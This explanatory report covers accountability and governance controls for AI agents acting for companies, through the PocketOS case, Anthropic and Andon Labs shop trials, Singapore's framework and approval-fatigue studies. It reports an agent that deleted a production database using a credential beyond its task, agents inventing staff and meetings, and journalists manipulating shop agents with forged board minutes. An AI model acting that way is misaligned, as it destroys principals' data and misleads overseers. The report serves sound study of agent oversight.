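# Governance controls for AI agents that act on a company's behalf: registration, decision logs, action limits, mandatory insurance and suspension

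## How AI agents come to act for a company, and who answers for them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, place orders and negotiate with suppliers. The company that puts an agent to work is its deployer, and the person or firm the agent deals with is the counterparty. Nobody can sue, fine or dismiss an agent, so a person or firm has to answer for any damage it does. Deployers, platforms and governments make this workable through governance controls, which they use to tie an agent to a responsible person, record what it does, limit it, stop it and keep money ready for those it harms.

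### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses relied on. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026.

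The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in a post on the social network X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it hit a mismatch in credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it then set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a credential that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent a single request. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, and according to Crane nobody there knew that it also gave access to everything else in the account. Railway's system carried out the deletion at once, without requiring confirmation. The volume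 held live data, which was deleted along with the backups, all in nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored the backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

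By 27 April, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the provider keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agreed that restoring the data took about 30 minutes once the two were in touch. That figure leaves out the earlier delay. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The customers got their records back after a lost weekend and a good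 deal of manual work.

The parties disagreed about who was at fault and about some of the facts. Crane blamed Cursor, which advertised protections against destructive commands, and Railway, which he accused of issuing credentials that could not be limited to a particular task. Abdelwahab answered that narrower credentials existed but conceded that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, and after the incident the company extended the same delay to requests from other software. Cooper described the cause to ABC as a "rogue customer AI" holding a credential with full permissions. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. American Legal Blogger (2026) put some of the fault on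 PocketOS, because its configuration did not require a person's approval before the agent ran an irreversible command.

When asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent produced a list of the safety rules it had been given, with an admission that it had broken each one. Crane presented this as a confession, but a model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects the process that led to the action. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an on-camera interview with Crane, makes this point and recommends session logs instead. ServiceNow has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software for controlling agents, but the conclusion is sound. The log of commands can establish what the agent did, while the agent's later explanation is at best a guess about why it did so.

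### Technical power and legal authority

A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software runs it in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then outputs the name of a tool and the details of how to use it. The surrounding program runs that tool and feeds the result back to the model, repeating the cycle until the task ends or something interrupts it. The OECD's definition, quoted in a 2026 client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes agents as "systems that perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy". In a company, that environment consists mostly of other firms' computers. The agent connects to them through an API, an interface that lets one program give instructions to another, and uses a credential to gain access.

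The receiving computer checks whether the credential is valid and covers the operation, but it cannot check whether the company that owns the account wants the operation done. Abdelwahab described Railway's arrangement this way, saying that the request was authenticated, so the API carried it out as it would have carried out a command from an engineer or a scheduled script. An agent can therefore do anything allowed by any credential it can find, including where the deployer never meant to give it access.

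Legal authority depends on whether the company agreed that the agent should do this kind of thing in its name. At PocketOS, the agent's access went beyond what the company had agreed to. The project's written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user requested them, but the credential let it run one anyway. Markus Brinsa (2026), in the business commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, treats instructions and access as two layers of authority and says that access usually determines how much damage is possible. The PocketOS case fits this view. A rule in a prompt changes what the model is likely to write, while a server that refuses the request prevents the deletion whatever the model writes.

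A platform's permission is separate from the user's. Baker McKenzie describes an early American case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of a shopping agent that entered customers' password-protected accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing. The agent had the customers' permission but not the marketplace's. The district court granted a preliminary injunction, declining to assume that a user's right to enter an account extends to the user's agent. The order is on hold pending an appeal, so companies cannot yet be sure whether a user's permission is enough.

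### Authority and vicarious liability

Courts have long decided when one person's acts bind another. Actual authority comes from what the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, has told the agent. This authority may be express, as when a company tells a purchasing clerk to buy paper for up to $5,000 a month, or implied, as when the clerk arranges delivery because buying paper plainly includes getting it to the building. A clerk who orders a $90,000 printer has exceeded that authority. If the PocketOS agent had been a human contractor, the written rule against destructive commands would have been strong evidence that it had no actual authority to delete the volume.

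Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Suppose the company gives the clerk the title of head of procurement, an official email address and a stack of order forms. A printer supplier who has never heard of the $5,000 limit may reasonably believe the order is authorized, and the company then owes the price. Likewise, if a limit on an AI agent exists only in the deployer's internal settings, it may not protect the deployer against a counterparty who could not see it. Baker McKenzie therefore advises companies to consider how they present an agent's authority to the people who deal with it, as well as which permissions they grant.

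Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer was not careless and often even if the employee disobeyed an instruction. A company is liable when its delivery driver speeds against company policy and crashes, but it may not be if the driver had taken the van on a private holiday. The doctrine is hard to apply to software because it normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and a program owes nobody a duty of care. A claimant harmed by an AI agent will often do better to argue that the deployer was itself careless, for example by leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it.

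### How the law reaches the deployer

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts and legislators have generally held deployers responsible on that basis. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such a contract cannot be denied legal effect merely because software formed it, so long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Baker McKenzie notes that this condition leaves judges to decide when attribution is appropriate. That decision is hard when an agent has gone beyond its instructions.

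The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care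 to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts. Because the chatbot only gave information and did not make deals or act on outside systems, Rivers did not have to decide what happens when software exceeds its authority.

California has since barred the kind of argument the airline made. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and Baker McKenzie stresses that defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. If a rental business had sued PocketOS in a California court, PocketOS could not have argued that the agent acted by itself. It could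 still have argued that nobody would expect a credential for managing domains to allow storage to be deleted, or that Railway's lack of a confirmation step was the larger cause. The rental business would still have had to prove its claim.

Federal regulators have moved in the same direction, so far mostly in speeches. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, objected to describing agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for agents. Ferguson also maintained that when AI companies had claimed a system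 escaped human control, the audit trails showed it doing what it had been told. He wants the FTC to use its existing powers before anyone writes new laws. Five days later, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers that AI labs' technology poses to consumers. The labs named develop models, and the inquiry had not yet produced any findings.

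Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out. They also fit the PocketOS case badly, because nobody told that tool to do what it did. Responsibility for an uninstructed act has to rest on some earlier human choice, such as connecting the agent to live systems or leaving a credential within its reach, and the question then becomes what the company knew or should have known. Ferguson applied a similar test as a commissioner in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He thought a provider answers for a customer's misuse only if it knows or has reason to know of the unlawful purpose.

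Hacking law has a clearer gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the same week as the FTC inquiry that civil and criminal hacking statutes do not extend easily to agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that a person access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into another firm's system while pursuing an innocent goal, a prosecutor may find that no person intended the break-in.

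### Four questions, and how far existing law answers them

An accountability gap exists when an agent causes harm and no person or firm can be identified, held liable or made to pay. This can happen for four reasons: the injured party cannot trace the agent to a deployer, there is no better evidence of what happened than the agent's own later description, no rule makes anyone liable, or the liable party does not have the money to pay.

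Baker McKenzie reads the law as generally holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable, and Ferguson takes a firmer view. If they are right, an opponent of special controls can argue that the gap has already closed, because a company is responsible for its agent just as it is for its other equipment, and that registers or compulsory insurance would only add expense. This objection is largely correct about liability. Under *Moffatt*, AB 316 and ordinary negligence law, a deployer has little room to deny responsibility for its software. The remaining disputes, over foreseeability or how to divide fault between deployer and supplier, are of a kind that courts routinely settle. Ohm's point about intent is an exception for one class of wrongs.

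The objection is much weaker for the other three questions. A lawsuit needs a named defendant. In the PocketOS case, the credential at least led back to a known customer of Railway, but a supplier who has negotiated by email with an agent using a throwaway address has no such credential to trace. Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that courts and regulators can work only on what they can see, which is why states came to require the registration of land, companies, cars and doctors. Yet the United States, she notes, has no registration regime specific to AI. She describes AI agents as new participants in the economy that are not yet subjects of the legal system.

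A judge can order a company to hand over its records, but not records it never made. Zweifel-Keegan expects that firms facing the FTC will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. He calls this a de facto federal standard. His forecast may well prove right, but it is based on one speech in Austin, where Ferguson announced no rule against keeping poor logs.

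The objection is weakest on payment. A judgment against a company with no money is worth little, and limited liability, the rule that owners do not normally pay a company's debts from their own money, usually stops the claimant from recovering from the owners instead. Economists and lawyers call a defendant that is too poor to pay the damages a court may order "judgment-proof", and the threat of damages does less to make such a defendant careful. PocketOS is a small business serving other small businesses. If the three months of bookings had stayed lost, its customers might have found out whether it could compensate all of them at once, but the bookings were recovered from Railway's second set of backups.

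Defenders of existing law have a good reply to part of this. If liability is clear, a solvent company that expects to lose lawsuits has its own reasons to keep logs, label its agents and buy insurance. This is plausible for an established firm with assets and a reputation, and it is an argument against regulating such firms heavily. But a thinly funded company, or one set up so that nobody can trace it, has little to lose from lawsuits, and it may run exactly the same agent.

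### The five controls

Registration lists an agent, or the company it manages, in a record that links it to a responsible person. A decision log records what an agent received, what it did, when, and under whose authority. An action limit restricts what the agent may do, for instance through a spending cap, a list of permitted tools, or an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. Mandatory insurance requires the deployer to insure against harm its agents cause, and a minimum capital rule serves a similar purpose by requiring the company to hold assets of its own. A deployer, platform or regulator can suspend an agent by stopping it or withdrawing its authority.

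Registration identifies who acted, and decision logs record what happened. Logs also help establish liability, since a court deciding whether a deployer was careless will start with what the deployer permitted and when it noticed trouble. Insurance and capital provide money to pay for losses, but companies must be able to buy the insurance, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

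Action limits and suspension relate less directly to the four questions. They mainly reduce the harm, so the answers matter less. An enforced limit does help with liability, because it is evidence of the authority the company actually granted and the care it took. It also helps with payment, because an insurer can more easily price a loss that has a ceiling. Suspension depends on registration, because nobody can withdraw the authority of an agent they cannot find. Under Hadfield's proposal for registering the most advanced AI models, for example, business customers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so a government could halt the model's use by suspending its registration.

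The faster an agent acts, the less suspension can achieve. No person could have stopped the PocketOS agent in nine seconds, and a kill switch, which stops an automated system at once, would have helped only if something other than a person had triggered it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a more useful control for this failure because it limits what any single request can do, which gives people time to notice and intervene.

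All five controls differ depending on where they are applied. An ordinary company that uses agents already has directors with legal duties, an entry in a companies register, a bank account and staff who can revoke a credential, even at a weekend. It adds controls for its agents by choice or because a platform, a customer's contract or a regulator requires them. Controls there typically fail through neglect. PocketOS is an example, if Abdelwahab is right that a narrower credential was available and nobody chose it.

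Some legislators and lawyers envision a company that an AI agent manages, with no employees and perhaps an owner who takes no part in its decisions. The agent would still not be a legal person, but the company it runs would be, so the company could own property, sign contracts and owe debts. Such a company may have nobody inside it with a reason to install controls, so the law that creates it has to make them conditions of its existence, as Delaware's draft AI company law would do with registration, records and suspension. Attribution is simple because the company is the party to every deal and its name is in the register. Collecting money from the company is harder, because it may have nothing in the bank even if its register entry is accurate.

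## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend and Andon Market

Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests the safety of AI agents, has let agents run vending machines, a shop and a café. The agents choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers, so the trials resemble the agent-managed company in Delaware's draft law, except that Andon Labs staff watch each business and step in when something goes wrong.

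### The first trial in Anthropic's office

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. Under its instructions, the agent owned the business, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. Its email tool could not send real messages. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

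The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a running joke among the staff, without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent made a large purchase of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and other customers used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

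On 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. The agent relied on these notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Since the agent could write false entries in its notes, a decision log used for accountability has to come from the surrounding software, which can record each message and tool call as it happens.

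### The second phase

Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), that December. By then it had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and made several additions.

| Addition | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-management software | Track customers, suppliers and orders | None given separately |
| Purchase cost shown for each item in stock | Prevent sales at a loss | None given separately |
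| Web browser | Check prices and delivery times, compare suppliers | Helped the agent to quote realistically |
| Payment links | Collect money before ordering | None given separately |
| Compulsory research before quoting for a new product | Stop careless prices and promises | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A second agent as chief executive, "Seymour Cash" | Set targets and approve financial decisions | Little help, and possibly a hindrance |
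| A third agent for custom merchandise, "Clothius" | Design and order clothing and gifts | Many products made a profit |

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic ranks the compulsory research among the most effective changes. This is plausible because an agent that has just looked up a cost is less likely to quote a price below it. But Anthropic also changed the model, the prompts and the tools over the same months, and says the two phases can't be cleanly separated. Its staff had also started to tire of pushing for discounts. To measure the procedures' effect, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new procedures, or the new model without them, with similar customers.

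People also stayed involved in running the shop. Anthropic gave the agent no access to a payment interface, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. Staff who happened to be reading the chat corrected other mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. A human approval step would have caught the job offer, but catching the onion contract also required a reviewer who knew about the 1958 law.

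### One agent supervising another

Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, was meant to be the shop's internal control. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does. The fall in discounts was therefore misleading on its own as a measure of the supervisor's success. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Seymour Cash, and points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

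Andon Labs uses agents for a narrower kind of supervision. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several technology companies, describes monitoring agents that look for obvious misconduct and report it at once. To save money, Andon Labs has each monitor read only a short stretch of messages, so the monitor often cannot tell whether a statement is true. The company therefore has another model review longer records from time to time, and its staff read nearly all the conversations with customers. The staff could read that many only because the network was small.

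One exchange in the report shows how much a monitor can miss. A co-founder asked an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who made sure its prices were fair. The agent invented a pricing team in which at least two people reviewed every change, and when pressed it made up four names. A counterparty or auditor who asks an agent what controls apply to it may get an equally convincing false answer, so they have to check with the deployer.

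### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the system. Joanna Stern's account of the three weeks, which To Vima republished, begins with the version in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked alone. The agent kept to its rules while a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although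 the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as supervisor. The pair refused price cuts for a while. Long came back with a forged document about the company's legal purpose and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on, Seymour accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. Like PocketOS's rule against destructive commands, the supervisor's authority existed only as text. If the checkout software had let only a named administrator change the minimum price, the forgery would not have changed what customers paid.

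Since the newsroom tested the same two set-ups as Anthropic's office, the customers probably explain much of the gap in results. The journalists were new to the game and good at getting people to talk, while Anthropic's staff had been dealing with the agent for months and sometimes corrected it to help it. The newsroom trial was also short, which left little time to recover from a bad week. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another cause, that the agent's context window had filled up and it had lost track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the public one. Nobody tested these explanations separately. The better results in the office's second phase therefore don't show that the agent could withstand determined customers.

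The newsroom's agent may also have had a spending limit. Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, a second-hand summary, reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could later place orders of up to $80 by itself. If that is right, either a person approved the PlayStation or nothing enforced the limit.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by Luna, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and hired the staff. According to SFist (2026), Luna scheduled no staff for opening day. Within weeks it had also ordered far more stock than the shop needed (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many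 Candles*, 2026).

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop missed that target. By September, after about four months, just under $62,000 of the budget remained, according to Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products and had spent about $26,000 on AI computing alone, before rent, wages and stock. Claudius had set prices too low, but Luna could also set them too high, asking $48 for a book whose label gave the price as $25. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that its AI costs also match or exceed its takings on many days.

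People have made some important decisions at Andon Market, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Fortune, 2026). Luna told the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask what anything cost. The staff labelled the goods anyway, but Luna still set the prices.

The shop's first dismissal also depended on people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.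 Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so a worker with a complaint can pursue a solvent company even if the shop runs out of money.

Someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from those of Andon Market's agent. The agent replied in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asked "the Board" when it got stuck. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is only the agent's own account. Andon Labs publishes the shop's finances, its prompts and which models it uses, so outsiders can at least compare these with what the agent writes.

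None of these trials gave an agent control of more than about $100,000, so they offer little guidance on how an agent would handle sums large enough to ruin a supplier. The models date from early 2025 to spring 2026, and later ones may make fewer of these mistakes, or different ones.

### A bargain worked through

The clearest example of an agent bargaining badly comes from Andon Labs' safety report. The company picked this extreme case from machines whose users try to trick the agent several times on most days. The report does not count the requests that agents handled sensibly, so it gives no failure rate.

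An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer whom the report calls Mark saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A price floor, which blocks any sale below a set amount, should have blocked this offer. The floor would have to count $50 of credit as $50 that the shop owes, because credit has no wholesale cost and a floor based on wholesale cost would have missed the offer.

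A second customer, Ben, then offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have done no harm. Ben told it to recalculate, and it agreed that 1,000 credits of $50 each were worth $50,000. It then asked Ben whether to create the order.

The shop needed an approval gate here, because the agent asked for consent from the person who stood to gain. A rule that any promise worth more than $100 needed approval from an Andon Labs employee could have stopped Ben's order. The software would have had to measure the value of what the shop was promising, $50,000, and add up related orders, since each credit was worth only $50. The company's staff did review outgoing email, and they stopped another agent's message to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who was only pretending to have a million dollars. A signed cap on the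 agent's spending would not have caught Ben's order, because the shop was selling and spent nothing.

The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. He spent another $13 on Happy Hour orders, which left him with $48,987 in credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, though at that point the agent had only promised future goods and no cash had left the account.

When someone questioned whether the Happy Hour was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, and listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection". A log taken from the payment system would have shown whether Ben had paid any money, and an alert on the total credit outstanding could have brought in a person much sooner. The agent eventually cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. If Ben had insisted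 on the deal, he would have struggled to argue that he reasonably believed the shop had authorised it, because the log would also have shown that he proposed the $50,000 figure himself after the agent had offered a fair exchange.

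## Singapore's framework for companies that use AI agents

Singapore's government has published guidance on what a company should settle before it puts an agent to work, whereas Anthropic and Andon Labs added many of their controls after an agent had lost money. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guide, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), MDDI calls it the first of its kind in the world. The current edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added case studies, a discussion of risks from several agents working together, and advice on checking whether the people who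 approve an agent's actions still pay attention.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Following the framework does not make a company immune from liability. An airline that had done everything IMDA recommends could still lose a case like *Moffatt* if its chatbot misled a customer.

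### The four parts

The first part covers risk before deployment. A company decides whether a job suits an agent by estimating how likely an error is and how much damage it could do. Damage depends on whether the agent can change records or only read them, what sensitive data it can reach, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Errors become more likely when the agent plans its own steps or reads outside material, such as web pages that may contain hostile instructions. The company then grants only the tools and data the job needs. It keeps a central list of its agents and their permissions, and ties each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule, employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

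Dayos, a Singapore automation company, applied the framework to its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent now handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. In its own account, Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no error rate.

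In the second part, IMDA asks the company to assign responsibility for the agent. Senior managers set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security staff protect it, and users report faults. Contracts should also set out the responsibilities of outside suppliers. The company decides which actions need a person's approval, and IMDA suggests requiring it before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The company then audits the approvals to see whether they still work.

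The third part covers technical controls. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. Such limits would have helped both PocketOS and the Wall Street Journal's vending machine. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything the credential doesn't allow.

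Before launch, the company tests whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. It repeats the tests, because the same input can produce different behaviour. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property group City Developments Limited would leak data between departments. Its testers logged in to restricted accounts, asked indirect questions about other departments, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. IMDA recommends that companies roll out agents gradually, keep failure logs that nobody can delete, and review an agent again when the model or its tools change.

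The fourth part concerns users. Companies should tell people who deal with the agent that it is an AI, what it may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact when it fails. Employees who work with it need training in its common errors and enough practice to do the job by hand if the agent is unavailable. IMDA proposes no test of whether employees can do this, but a company could switch the agent off for a day and check whether they can still process orders.

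### A purchasing agent in a small company

IMDA does not supply a form for the internal register. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose one for small and medium-sized companies, together with a one-page "agent charter" listing what an agent may and may not do. They have not tested their proposal in companies. The entry below adapts it to an imaginary furniture maker whose agent reorders materials.

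| Register entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | PUR-01, with its own login and no use of employees' accounts |
| Owner | Head of purchasing |
| Technical owner | IT manager |
| Purpose | Reorder stocked materials from approved suppliers when stock runs low |
| Model version | Claude Sonnet 5, with no change of model until the tests have been repeated |
| Permitted tools | Read the stock system, email approved suppliers, create purchase orders |
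| Data access | Stock levels, price lists and past orders, but no payroll, customer or bank data |
| Who can stop it | Head of purchasing, or the IT duty officer outside working hours |
| How to stop it | Revoke the agent's login and block its queued orders |

An authority table sets out what the agent may do alone and where the approval gates are.

| Action | Agent alone | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
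| Order from an approved supplier | Up to $2,000 an order and $10,000 a week | Head of purchasing up to $20,000, finance director above that |
| Pay over 10% more than last time | No | Head of purchasing |
| Use a new supplier | No | Head of purchasing, after a check by finance |
| Pay an invoice or change a supplier's bank details | Never | None, because finance staff do this without the agent |

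Suppose the agent orders $1,400 of screws on Monday, and the order system accepts the order. The agent then places timber orders of $1,900 each. The fifth would bring the week's total to $10,900, so the system holds it. The head of purchasing should see all five timber orders, because together they are a $9,500 purchase and the last one alone would look routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns more generally that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

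The order system must enforce these limits, and the company should test them before launch by trying to order $2,001 of timber, add a supplier and exceed the weekly total. It should also send the agent a supplier's email telling it to ignore its limits. Koch and Wellbrock recommend first running the agent in "shadow mode", in which it works on real cases alongside staff but its decisions have no outside effect. Because of apparent authority, the company should also tell its suppliers in writing that orders above $2,000 need a manager's confirmation.

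The company should also rehearse stopping the agent. Revoking the agent's login prevents new orders but does not cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted, so someone has to review those. If nobody is available to approve a request, IMDA advises refusing it by default.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

Approval gates depend on people reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files.

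Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model reviewing the same commands blocked 89% of them.

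Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so this is a vendor's study of its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they couldn't lose any code of their own. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the sessions, because the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic found that ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans probably need correcting more often than single commands do, but the gap suggests that people will still review a decision when it is substantial.

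Human review did better in an independently funded experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of these seven actions. They may have done better partly because they faced far fewer requests than Anthropic's testers and each request was in plain language.

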